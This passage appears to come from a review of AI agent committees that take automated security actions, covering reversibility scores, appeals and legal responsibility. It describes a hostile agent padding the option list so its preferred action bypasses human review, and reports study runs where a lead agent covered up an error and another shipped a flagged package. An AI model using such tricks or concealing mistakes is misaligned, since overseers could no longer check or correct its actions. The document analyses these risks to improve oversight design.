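Renewal is useful only if it brings in new evidence. Suppose each renewal depends on a new check, independent of the first vote, that recognises 80% of attacks and mistakes 10% of harmless cases for attacks. Of the 55 false alarms in the example, about 50 would end at the first renewal, but the software would also reconnect 17 of the 85 real attackers. An operator could reduce that number by ending a response only when there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, such as an entry in the IT department's calendar,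 but more false alarms would then continue.

Responses can also start mild and become more severe. In the server example, software could end the session first, wait two minutes, and isolate the server only if the renaming resumed. The first step also helps test whether the alert was correct. If someone from the IT department calls to ask why the migration stopped, the alert was probably false. If another account starts renaming files straight away, an attack becomes more likely. Staging the response preserves some of the evidence that immediate isolation would have destroyed, but it gives a real attacker two more minutes.

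A response that affects many machines can be applied in stages, to progressively larger groups. Software might block a suspicious program on four computers before blocking it on 400, and stop if the first four can no longer do their normal work. This reveals side effects of the block, but not whether the program was malicious.

Discord also meant to respond in stages, first pausing uploads, then reviewing the case, then imposing a penalty if the reviewer found a violation. The bug in effect put the penalty first. A program that carries out staged responses could guard against this by refusing any ban without a completed review attached.

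### Deciding which responses can run automatically

A designer can limit automation to the responses that are easier to undo. *SENTINEL-RL* classes quarantining an email or ending a live session as reversible, and lets these responses run once the critic agent has validated them. Responses it classes as irreversible, such as disconnecting a machine or shutting down a network segment, require a person's approval. In the server example, the software could end the session without a person's approval, but could not isolate the server.

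This classification seems to mix up ease of reversal and disruption. Reconnecting a server is technically simple, but no command can recover work a user had not saved when the session ended. The two responses differ in how much disruption they cause before anyone reverses them. Rating the two properties separately would be clearer.

*SENTINEL-RL* also requires the system to write a rollback script for every action it proposes, so an analyst can reverse it with one click. The published results cover detection and speed but not whether these scripts work. The paper is also inconsistent about how much runs automatically. One passage allows reversible containment without approval, while another rules out any change to infrastructure until a person clicks a button.

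Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reversibility and disruption in one score. Their system, GuardedAct, repairs faults in online services made up of many small programs. A single language model proposes several repairs, so there is no vote, but a committee could use the same score to decide which of its responses need approval.

GuardedAct first tries each repair on a simulated copy of the service and estimates the repair's blast radius, which is how much of the service it would disrupt if it went wrong. The estimate covers every program within three links of the repair's target. GuardedAct gives each program a weight based on its traffic, multiplies that weight by the share of the simulated period in which the program runs badly, and adds up the results. A program runs badly if its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its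 error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

The score, called rollback confidence, is:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Here r is how easy this type of repair is to undo, from 0 to 1, and Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered. Cai and colleagues set the values of r using 30 past recoveries labelled by hand. A repair runs automatically if its score is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a person.

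Suppose a repair's blast radius is half of Bmax. If the repair is a restart, r is 0.10 and the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55, so a person has to review it. If the repair restores an earlier configuration, r is 0.90 and the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, so it runs. Rearranging the formula gives the largest relative blast radius at which each type of repair can run automatically:

| Repair | r | Runs automatically if B/Bmax is at most |
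|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any value |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Drain a program of work | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restart a program | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The first row shows that ease of reversal can outweigh any amount of disruption. B cannot exceed Bmax, so restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.90 and is never sent to a person, even when it is the most disruptive repair on the list.

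A more serious weakness is that Bmax depends on the other options. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2 and the most disruptive alternative has one of 4. The restart scores 0.55 and goes to a person. If the model also proposes a drastic repair with a blast radius of 10, the restart's score rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.82 and it runs automatically, although it is no safer. If the restart is the only option, it scores 0.10 however little it would disrupt.

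In a committee, a hostile agent that drafts the options could exploit this by adding an extreme response that nobody would vote for, so that the response it wanted would run without human review. Comparing every blast radius with a fixed maximum would prevent this. GuardedAct already labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with those from 50 past incidents, but the formula for the automatic decision does not use these labels. GuardedAct could also block any repair labelled high risk.

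Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct in 500 trials, covering five kinds of fault in a sample social network in a test environment. Repairs disrupted 5.2% of the previously healthy programs, compared with 25.6% when a language model's repairs ran unchecked. GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to people, so these results come from a partly automated system. When a repair failed its health check, rolling it back worked 90% of the time, compared with 55% for the unchecked repairs.

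The threshold sets how much the system does alone. As the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, while the share of actions sent to people grew from 5% to 80%. The recovery rate fell from 94% to 65% because more repairs were waiting for a person.

### When a known mistake still stands

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair aimed at the wrong program can look safe in the simulation and run automatically. A high score means only that the action would do little damage or be easy to reverse. Someone still has to notice the mistake and have the power to correct it.

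The simulated incident with the two network gateways shows that agents can notice an error without correcting it. The analyst agent objected to the wrong target, but the lead agent kept it and told the analyst only to note the conflict in its own report. The run still scored 0.71 out of 1.

In this family of scenarios in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, one agent has private instructions to cover up what happened, and in this case that agent was the lead. The case is therefore evidence about a dishonest coordinator more than an honest but mistaken one. But the same study describes a software release in which a security agent marked a package as malicious and the agent in charge shipped it anyway. In more than 2,500 recorded runs, the researchers also found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source unless the procedure forced it to.

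Like the analyst, Discord's reviewers reached the right conclusion, but it had no effect because nothing linked the finding to the command. A committee's software could provide that link. When an agent cites a record that points to a different target, the software could suspend the response, or replace it with a milder hold, and then call a new vote on the target. Limiting each agent to one such objection per case would keep a hostile agent from blocking every response.

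When a reviewer clears an account or a server, software should issue the command that restores it, then test whether the owner can log in or the server responds. If the test fails, the case should stay open and go to someone who can restore access by hand.

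## How can those affected appeal?

People can appeal a committee's decision to cut off their server, session or account only if they learn what happened and can reach a reviewer with the power to reverse it. A second vote by similar agents is a poor substitute for that reviewer because it tends to repeat the first committee's mistakes. Most of the evidence on real appeals comes from online platforms, where users challenge bans and deleted posts. Few designs for AI agents describe an appeal process.

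### What an appeal needs

Suppose the committee isolates the server in the middle of the migration. To get it back, the IT department needs the following:

| Part of an appeal | In the server example |
|---|---|
| Notice | A message that the committee isolated the server, with the time and a case number |
| Reasons | The threat the committee thought it had found |
| Access to the record | The log entries the agents relied on, and their votes |
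| Standing | A rule on who may appeal, such as the IT department or the staff who need the files |
| A deadline | A time limit for appealing, and another for answering |
| An independent reviewer | Someone who did not take part in the vote and can look beyond its evidence |
| Power to reverse | Authority to make the software reconnect the server |
| An interim rule | A decision on whether the server stays isolated during the appeal |

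Leaving out any one of these can make the others useless. For example, Discord's reviewers cleared thousands of banned accounts, but the software did not lift the bans.

Notifying the affected person is harder in security than elsewhere. If an intruder has taken over an employee's account, a message to that account warns the intruder and may never reach the employee. The software should use a separate channel, such as a phone number the company already holds. Full access to the record could also show an attacker how to avoid detection. One compromise is to show the reviewer everything, but show the person appealing only the suspected threat and the records about their own account.

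People harmed by a missed threat should also have the right to appeal. If the committee leaves a fraudulent account open, the fraud victims have as much reason to appeal as the owner of a wrongly suspended account.

The interim rule for a response under appeal depends on how much harm it does to leave a mistaken response in place or to lift a correct one. In the earlier example, 85 of the 140 responses from the committee with correlated errors stop real attacks and 55 are false alarms. If everyone appealed and each appeal lifted the response at once, 55 harmless users and 85 attackers would regain access. That would be worthwhile only if an hour of wrongful isolation did more than one and a half times as much harm as an hour of access for an attacker. With ransomware it almost certainly would not, so the server should stay isolated until a reviewer answers, which should happen quickly. For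 a suspended account, a milder restriction may be enough, such as letting the owner read messages but not send them.

Public descriptions of agent systems rarely include a way to challenge an agent's action. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals and security guidance. Of these 63 documents, 37 clearly described records for monitoring what agents did, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. Two clearly described recovery, and four clearly described a checker independent of the agent. The sample favoured detailed documents and the count covers only what developers had published, so some systems may have appeals that nobody has described. Shi and DiFranzo also point out that an operator can hold a complete log while the person affected has no notice of the action and no reference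 number for it.

### Why a vote may give no reasons

Three agents vote on whether to isolate a server. One believes it has found ransomware, another believes an intruder is using stolen credentials, and the third finds neither:

| Agent | Ransomware? | Stolen credentials? | Isolate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

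Two of the three vote to isolate the server, so the software does. But a majority rejects each ground for doing so. If the IT department proves that nothing on the server is encrypted, the operator can reply that the committee never concluded there was ransomware. The operator could reply in the same way to proof that no credentials were stolen.

This is an example of the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No rule can avoid such contradictions for every possible set of votes if it treats all voters alike and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. A committee therefore has to give up something, and there are several ways to do it:

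| Method | Result for the three agents | What the person appealing can challenge | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only on the action | Isolate | No agreed ground | The operator can disown any ground |
| Vote on grounds first, and act only if one has a majority | No action | One agreed ground | More misses |
| Vote on the action, and publish each agent's ground | Isolate | Every ground separately | The grounds may conflict |
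| Discuss the case, then vote | Depends on the discussion | Possibly one agreed ground | A confident mistake can spread |

Voting on grounds first gives the clearest reasons, but a committee can miss many attacks when its agents recognise that something is wrong and disagree about what. Suppose that during a ransomware attack each of seven independent agents names ransomware 50% of the time, names stolen credentials 30% of the time and finds nothing 20% of the time. At least four would vote to act in about 97% of attacks. At least four would agree on the same ground in only about 63% of attacks, and in about one in five of those they would agree on the wrong one.

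Publishing each agent's reason for its vote avoids these misses and still gives people something to challenge. The operator could then subtract any votes based on a reason the appeal disproved. If three of seven agents vote for a response because of ransomware, two vote for it because of stolen credentials, and the threshold is four votes, disproving either reason ends the response. An agent might reasonably want to keep its vote for a different reason, but the person appealing should then have a chance to answer that reason. Agents should also record their reasons when they vote, since a language model asked afterwards may give a plausible reason that didn't influence its vote.

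*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, and cites the discursive dilemma as a reason to discuss entries before voting. Each vote carries a tag from a fixed list, such as "inaccurate", "unsourced" or "harmful". A security committee could use tags like "ransomware" and "stolen credentials", which would show whether the majority agreed on a reason. But two agents can choose the same tag because of different evidence, so the record should also contain the log entries each agent relied on.

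There is no evidence yet that discussion resolves the dilemma. In Johnson's simulations, 82.6% of accepted entries were good with discussion and 82.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The program represented discussion only as an improvement in a participant's accuracy, so the simulated agents did not exchange arguments.

### Appealing to a second committee

An appeal to a fresh panel of AI agents may achieve little, although an operator might offer one because it would be quick and cheap. In Li and Hai's model of correlated errors, a very large panel is wrong whenever W, which represents how misleading a case is to every agent, exceeds a limit that depends on the agents' accuracy and error correlation. A second very large panel that runs on similar models and reads the same evidence has the same W and the same limit, so it is wrong in exactly the same cases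 as the first and corrects none of its errors.

With smaller panels, the agents' individual errors make some difference. The table shows what would happen if all 140 parties in the example appealed to a second panel of seven, which also needs four votes to keep the response in force:

| Second panel | False alarms reversed, out of 55 | Attackers reconnected, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by the same cases as the first | 21 | 5 |
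| Makes mistakes unrelated to the first panel's | 52 | 13 |

The similar panel leaves 34 false alarms and raises the number of missed attacks from 15 to 20. Requiring five votes instead of four in the original decision would have produced 31 false alarms and 23 missed attacks. The appeal therefore has about the same effect as a slightly stricter threshold, except that people are cut off while they wait.

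An appeal panel that excludes the original voters can still repeat their errors. Johnson sends disputes to such a panel, but acknowledges that reviewers built on the same model share the same blind spots. The protocol also requires stronger support to remove an accepted entry than to accept it. A similar rule for threat responses would make wrongful isolations harder to reverse than to impose.

New evidence is the most direct way to make an appeal panel less likely to repeat the first panel's mistakes, because it can make the case less misleading. Once the calendar entry for the migration is in the file, even the original agents may vote differently. Using different models can also help if the operator has measured their errors and found that they make different mistakes.

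A human reviewer can help most by doing something the agents did not, such as phoning the IT department. Reviewers would also be less tempted to defer to the committee's verdict if they saw it only after forming their own view.

### What evidence should overturn a decision?

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time. An explanation can provide recourse without making the decision contestable. For example, if the IT department learns that the committee would not have isolated the server if the server had renamed fewer than 500 files a minute, the department can run its next migration more slowly. But the explanation does not show that the isolation was wrong,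 and it would be equally useful to an attacker.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a limit on three common methods of explaining a model's decisions. When such an explanation conflicts with a sound human intuition, it can establish at most that the model makes a mistake on some similar case, so the decision being appealed may still be right. They propose three better grounds for reversing a decision: incorrect data, relevant evidence that the system did not consider, and disagreement among equally good models.

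Incorrect data is the simplest ground for appeal to apply to a committee. Suppose an outdated staff directory lists a server's migration account as belonging to an office employee, and the agents vote to isolate the server partly because of this. The operator can correct the entry and ask the same agents to vote again. Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so the operator should also repeat the vote several times with the original entry to check that the correction made the difference.

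Huang and Grote suggest letting people themselves test a limited number of changes to the data, and Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this kind of access. In security, this access would let an intruder practise against the committee, so a reviewer could run the tests for the person appealing.

If no agent had checked the calendar, the calendar entry would be neglected evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of all the evidence will, on average, make no more mistakes with additional evidence than without it. Real agents fall short of that ideal, and an attacker could forge a calendar entry. The researchers acknowledge that their approach works best when both sides want the decision to be correct, and an intruder doesn't want that. A reviewer should therefore confirm new evidence with a source that the person appealing does not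 control.

Disagreement among models is weaker evidence against a committee than against a single model. If 14 of 20 equally good models would isolate the server and six would not, at least six are wrong, whichever answer is right. A system that relies on one of those models, chosen more or less arbitrarily, would therefore have an error rate of at least 30% on cases like this one. But a committee acts on the majority, which may well be right.

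Freiesleben and colleagues think people in the EU arguably already have a legal right to such evidence under data protection law. They also note that the right to contest a decision means little without that evidence.

### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, turns several parts of an appeal into legal duties. It covers a platform that suspends a user's account, but not a company that isolates its own server. Three articles matter most here:

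- Article 17 requires the service to give affected users a statement of reasons. It must include the facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automated means, and the ways to seek redress.
- Article 20 requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and to reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that it was unjustified.
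- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body cannot impose a binding settlement.

Article 20 also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not take "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This limit does not cover the original decision, so a platform could let a committee of agents suspend an account but could not leave the complaint to a second committee of agents alone. The wording does not specify how closely staff must examine each case, so it is unclear whether a person who approves hundreds of AI verdicts an hour would satisfy it.

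People who appeal content moderation decisions often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

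Both percentages combine decisions by software with decisions by people, and deleted posts with suspended accounts, so neither is an error rate for automated moderation. People who think they have a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would raise the reversal rate. But many people with a good case never appeal, so the number of reversals may still understate the number of mistakes.

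Outside review depends heavily on access to the record, as shown by the experience of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies. *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (MLex, 2025) says that the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on between November 2024 and August 2025. It also says that platforms cooperated inconsistently, so the centre may not have been able to examine all of these cases fully. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* (Page, 2026) reports that platforms obstructed the centre's attempts to review suspended accounts. An outside reviewer of a security committee would have the same difficulty if the operator withheld the logs.

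The centre also hears appeals against a platform's failure to act. Page reports that, in the year to March 2026, the centre overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left reported hate speech online. Appeals can therefore reveal misses as well as false alarms, if the people harmed by a miss have the right to appeal.

Demand for outside review is growing. Courthouse News reports that the centre received more than 24,000 complaints over the same year. A committee that makes thousands of decisions a day would need a way to handle unfounded appeals without discouraging genuine ones. Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work*, which analyses figures that platforms reported for the second half of 2025, finds that platforms suspended far more people for filing unfounded complaints than for filing unfounded reports about others. It also finds that platforms reversed their decisions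 in about four in ten complaints, so a strict limit on appeals would probably block many justified ones.

### Meta's account bans

The Oversight Board reviews content decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Board's first decision on a permanent account ban. In 2025 Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban because these threats were severe, but criticised how Meta bans accounts more generally.

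Meta referred the case to the Board, which received no statement from the banned user. Under the Board's current rules, users cannot appeal to it when Meta disables their accounts. The journalist had no effective route for her complaint either. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board noted that someone without such contacts could not have done this.

The case drew more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Some said strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. Many believed software had decided both the ban and the appeal. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* presents the lack of "meaningful assistance" for banned users as a Board finding, but the decision attributes that complaint to the commenters. Because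 the commenters were self-selected, their comments give examples of what can go wrong but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

The decision contains no formal recommendations, because the Board treated the case as a pilot. It sets out principles for platforms instead, several of which would suit a committee of agents:

- Tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal.
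- Explain what part automation played in the review and the penalty.
- Keep the reasons and the appeal available to people who can no longer log in.
- Let users explain their appeal in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.

It is easy to overlook that an automated response may block the appeal against it. If the response isolates the server that hosts the company's appeal form, or suspends the only account a person can use to sign in to the form, those affected cannot use it.

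The Oversight Board also found too few options between mild and severe penalties. Meta bars Instagram accounts that break its rules from live broadcasting for set periods, but does not temporarily suspend them. The next step is a permanent ban. A reviewer who can only uphold or cancel a ban may uphold one that is too harsh because cancelling it seems worse. In the server example, the reviewer should be able to replace isolation with a limit on file changes.

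This kind of review is much too slow for urgent cases. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), the Board selected the case on 20 January and published its decision on 4 June. The Board could correct a general policy in that time, but someone waiting to get a server back needs an answer within hours.

### When the sanctioned party is an agent

An agent cut off from a system may be unable to appeal for itself. Many agents keep no memory between tasks, so a restarted agent may not know about an earlier sanction. Johnson's protocol therefore lets agents and operators look up each agent's status, and it notifies the operator of more serious sanctions. The operator is often better placed than the agent to respond, since it can pause the agent and repair the fault.

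Johnson also separates quarantine from punishment. The protocol quarantines an agent that makes scattered, random errors, because it has probably malfunctioned. Quarantine reduces the weight of the agent's votes and delays the review of its contributions, but does not count as an offence. If an agent's errors follow a pattern that suggests deliberate manipulation, it faces sanctions that begin with a warning and can end in a ban. A quarantined agent faces the same sanctions if nobody repairs it within a time limit.

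The distinction lets a committee contain an agent before anyone knows whether it is hostile. If a later diagnosis shows that a sanctioned agent was merely broken, the protocol can reclassify it. But a hostile agent could add random errors to appear broken, and an honest agent with a consistent fault could look hostile. The operator should be able to challenge the classification with evidence such as test results or a record of a faulty update.

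Johnson claims that the probability of a serious sanction against an honest or broken agent stays below a maximum, and argues for this informally from three features. Violations must accumulate within 50 rounds, so occasional errors should not lead to serious sanctions. Quarantine diverts broken agents, and reclassification corrects mistakes afterwards. None of these features gives a number for the maximum. Reclassification can shorten a wrongful sanction, but it cannot make one less likely.

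The simulations do not support the claim either. They involved 100 simple agents, and Johnson reports that none received a sanction in any run. Yet the results also list wrongful serious sanctions for 3.3% of honest and broken agents in one scenario and 6.8% in the other, and these figures are the same when sanctions are switched off. The two statements contradict each other as written, so the percentages may measure something else.

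The protocol's dispute procedure covers entries in the knowledge store, not sanctions against agents. If the vote on an entry is unclear or contested, an arbiter examines whether the process was fair but does not judge the entry itself. A person reviews the case if someone contests the arbiter's decision. A security appeal would also have to examine the decision itself, because a committee can follow every step correctly and still mistake a migration for ransomware. Only agents with a high reputation can file ordinary disputes. If the same rule applied to sanctions, an agent could lose its right to appeal because of the penalty it wanted to challenge.

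*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes giving rule-making, execution and adjudication to separate branches to prevent a "logic monopoly", in which one agent plans an action, carries it out and judges the result. The adjudicating branch checks results before the system releases them or takes an irreversible action, and escalates disputes to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions under rules written into blockchain software. Ruan describes the wider system as "human-governed", so people are presumably meant to have the final say.

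Checking an irreversible action before it happens is better than hearing an appeal that cannot undo it, but a ransomware attack may not leave time for the check. Separating the branches prevents an agent from judging its own work, but does not make the judges' errors independent of the agent's.

Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical financial settlement, which does not test whether the panel would correct wrong decisions. The working paper is from the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on NetX's own blockchain and token. An independent test could give the panel a set of past responses, some of them known false alarms, and count how many of each kind it reversed.

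## Who answers for a wrong response?

The organisation that deploys a committee is usually best placed to answer for its mistakes, because it chose to automate the response, normally controls the voting rule, and can compensate the people it cuts off. It may be able to recover part of the cost from a supplier whose fault contributed to the mistake. Voting makes it harder to tell which agent caused a mistake, but the organisation can owe people an explanation and compensation before anyone works that out.

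### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the committee isolates the server during the migration, and customers cannot place orders for an afternoon. Someone who asks who is responsible could mean any of four things:

- Causal contribution: whose actions helped to bring the isolation about?
- Moral blame: who acted wrongly or carelessly?
- Legal liability: who has to pay compensation or face a penalty?
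- The duty to explain: who has to say what happened and why?

The answers can differ. The employee who started the migration on schedule helped to cause the isolation but did nothing wrong. An employer may be liable for an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself. Several parties could answer for the server in one way or another:

| Party | Contribution | When it would be at fault |
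|---|---|---|
| The company that deploys the committee | Let software isolate servers without approval | It never measured how often the committee was wrong |
| The model suppliers | Built models that mistook the migration for ransomware | They hid a known weakness or released a faulty update |
| Whoever set the threshold | Made four votes enough | They ignored the cost of false alarms |
| The data provider | Supplied the records that the agents read | It left the migration off the calendar |
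| The agents | Voted to isolate the server | Only if a program can be at fault |

The person who set the voting threshold usually works for the company, but if a security product comes with a default of four votes, its supplier set the threshold. The agents are the weakest candidates for responsibility because they own nothing they could use to compensate anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) states that no AI system yet has legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and be sued.

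### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that any of the people in the table can fairly be held responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, trace this doubt to Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
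2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, after its makers have finished with it.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control everything it does.
4. So they are not responsible for some of the harm it does.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either, which leaves nobody.

The models in a committee may not learn while they are in use, but their votes still vary with the evidence, the instructions and the supplier's updates. Nobody can predict every vote, so the argument has some force even if the models never change.

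Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the problem into four gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot understand or explain their part in the harm. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from an institution that exercises power over them. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when people do not see preventing the harm as their job. A company can narrow the last three by keeping good records and naming someone to run the committee, even if nobody is to blame.

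The main reply to Matthias is that people deploy the committee and choose its rule, and they can predict the consequences. In the earlier example with correlated errors, whoever requires four votes instead of six accepts 39 more false alarms per 1,000 alerts in exchange for 18 fewer misses. They can predict that the committee will isolate some harmless servers, though not which ones.

The law often takes a similar view. Blycha and colleagues cite cases from several countries in which the defendant needed only to have been able to foresee the kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it happened. They add that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make it harder for a company to claim it could not have expected such behaviour.

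This reply shows that someone can answer for the policy, but not always that someone deserves blame. If the company measured its error rates and weighed the consequences sensibly, the false alarms may be the result of a defensible choice. The company would still owe an explanation, and arguably compensation, to the people harmed. The reply is weaker when the company could not have known about the risk, for example because a supplier changed its model without warning. In that case the supplier has more to answer for.

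### Which vote caused the response?

Suppose each of the seven agents runs on a different supplier's model, and the software isolates the server because exactly four agents voted for it. Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Removing any one of the four votes would have left three, too few to isolate the server. By this test, each vote was a cause, although none could have isolated the server alone.

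The test fails if five agents voted for isolation, because the software would still have isolated the server with any four of those votes. Each supplier can truthfully say that its model's vote made no difference, even though the five votes together plainly caused the isolation.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which avoids this result. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Any four of the five votes are just enough to isolate the server, so each vote is a necessary part of a sufficient set, and all five count as causes.

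This problem would arise often. In the example with correlated errors, about 31 of the 55 false alarms pass with five or more votes, so no single vote is decisive in them. The other 24 or so pass with exactly four. If the agents' errors were independent, more than nine in ten false alarms would pass with exactly four votes. Shared mistakes therefore make it harder to trace a response to one agent.

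But when several agents make the same mistake, a shared cause is often decisive. If all five agents voted to isolate the server because the migration was missing from the calendar, one calendar entry could have prevented the response. If one supplier's model cast three of the five votes, removing that model would have left only two. The threshold was also decisive, because five votes would not have been enough if the rule had required six. An investigator should therefore test the rule, the data and each supplier's votes as a group, as well as individual votes.

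In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of degrees of causal responsibility. A vote's score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for this one to become decisive. Each vote for isolation scores 1 if exactly four agents voted for it, 1/2 if five did and 1/4 if all seven did. These scores would be a poor way to divide a bill, since five scores of 1/2 add up to 2.5 rather than 1. They also give each supplier a lower score when every model makes the same mistake, even an obvious one.

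None of these tests establishes fault. A supplier may have told the company that its model votes to act in 10% of harmless cases. If the model does so at that rate, each wrong vote helps cause a false alarm, but the supplier has delivered what it promised.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that, in some groups of people and AI agents, no fair division of responsibility is possible. In their model, a division gives each person and agent a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They require it to meet four conditions:

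- Attributability: only those whose actions affect the probability of the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given the outcome, based on their own action and information.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is more than a token amount.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem covers groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent, so that each influences what the other does next. It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If A is the lowest such product among the agents in these loops, and n is the number of members in the smallest loop, no division can meet all four conditions when:

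A > 1 − 1/n

The proof considers an outcome that only the members of that loop can affect, so only they can share responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can predict this outcome with a probability above 1 − A. The shares of n members can therefore add up to at most n × (1 − A), but completeness requires them to add up to 1. With three members and an autonomy of A = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, each could bear at most 19% of the responsibility. Together they could bear at most 57%, leaving 43% that nobody can bear.

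The theorem also rests on three assumptions. Each agent's behaviour must be a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what the agent would do independently. Members must be able to foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it. The loop must settle into one stable state, so the theorem does not apply to debates in which agents keep changing their answers.

The theorem requires a person in the loop, which excludes most fully automated committees, because no person responds between the alert and the command. Agents that debate form a loop, but it contains no people. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their theorem does not apply to such systems, however autonomous the agents are. The theorem fits *LiaisonAgent* better, because that system questions an employee and acts on the reply, which makes a loop of two with a limit of 0.5.

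The foreseeability bound is also hard to accept. An operator who knows that 55 in 1,000 alerts will end in a false alarm could bear at most 5.5% of the responsibility for any one false alarm. The rarer a harm was, the less responsibility anyone could bear for it, even if everyone knew it would happen eventually. Rare outcomes also weaken the claim that a fair division always exists below the limit, because the proof assumes that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, and for a rare outcome they may not.

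Attributability has a similar weakness. Tibebu and Shemtaga base it on the NESS test, but their formula changes one member's action at a time, as the but-for test does. With the five votes for isolation held fixed, the formula gives each of them an effect of zero. It gives each agent some effect only when it averages over the ways the other agents might have voted.

They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs to have caused the outcome. A company that answers for its whole committee comes close to this case, since it does not need to assign each agent a share of the responsibility.

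### Dividing responsibility by duty

A more practical approach is to ask which party failed to do something it should have done. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows a method from the regulation of driverless cars, which may drive themselves only under declared conditions, such as certain roads and weather. Its version for security agents declares which machines an agent may act on, when, with what kinds of data and using which responses. In one example, the agent may isolate ordinary computers during normal operation but may only give advice during a migration.

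Their main scenario closely resembles the server example: an agent isolates an important server during an approved migration, which disrupts a service that customers use. Kang and colleagues divide the responsibility as follows:

| Party | Duties | Failure in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Declare the agent's limits, keep logs and apply updates | Did not tell the agent about the migration |
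| Supplier | Test the agent within its limits, disclose weaknesses and issue safe updates | Did not test well enough how the agent responds when its data changes |
| Infrastructure provider | Deliver reliable evidence | Did not deliver logs good enough to serve as evidence |

It is unclear what the infrastructure provider did wrong, because the same scenario passes the framework's check on evidence. The best-supported finding is the failure to share the migration schedule, since the agent would have needed it to recognise that it should not act.

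Kang and colleagues also propose a measure of how much the deployer has to answer for:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the declared limits) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if a required safeguard failed)

P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. In the migration scenario, α counts in full because the action was outside the limits that should have applied. With a fully automated committee, P may be close to zero, so β would count almost in full even when the committee stayed within its limits. A company is therefore more accountable under this measure if it removes the person who could override the committee. The measure does not set damages, and Kang and colleagues do not suggest values for the weights.

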